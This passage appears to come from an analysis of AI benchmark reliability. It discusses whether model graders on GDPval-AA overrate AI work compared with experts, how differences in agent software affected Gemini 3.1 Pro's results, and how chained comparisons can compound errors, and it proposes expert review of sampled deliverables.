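The graders may rate AI systems' work more highly than experts do. But the two sets of results also come from different agent software, which could have made a large difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis reported at the launch that on AA-Briefcase, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked at images of its own files about once every ten tasks, compared with 12 times per task for Claude Opus 4.8. GDPval-AA's ratings also depend on chains of comparisons between AI systems. If the systems' strengths don't fit on a single scale, small inconsistencies along a chain can add up to a large error in the estimated gap between a human professional and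 the best system.

Four models aren't enough to tell how often the leaderboard's order is wrong, and none of them is near the top any more. The published results for the current leaders contain only model graders' verdicts. To show whether the graders' errors favour some systems over others, experts would have to judge a random sample of the same pairs of deliverables, with enough work from each leading system.
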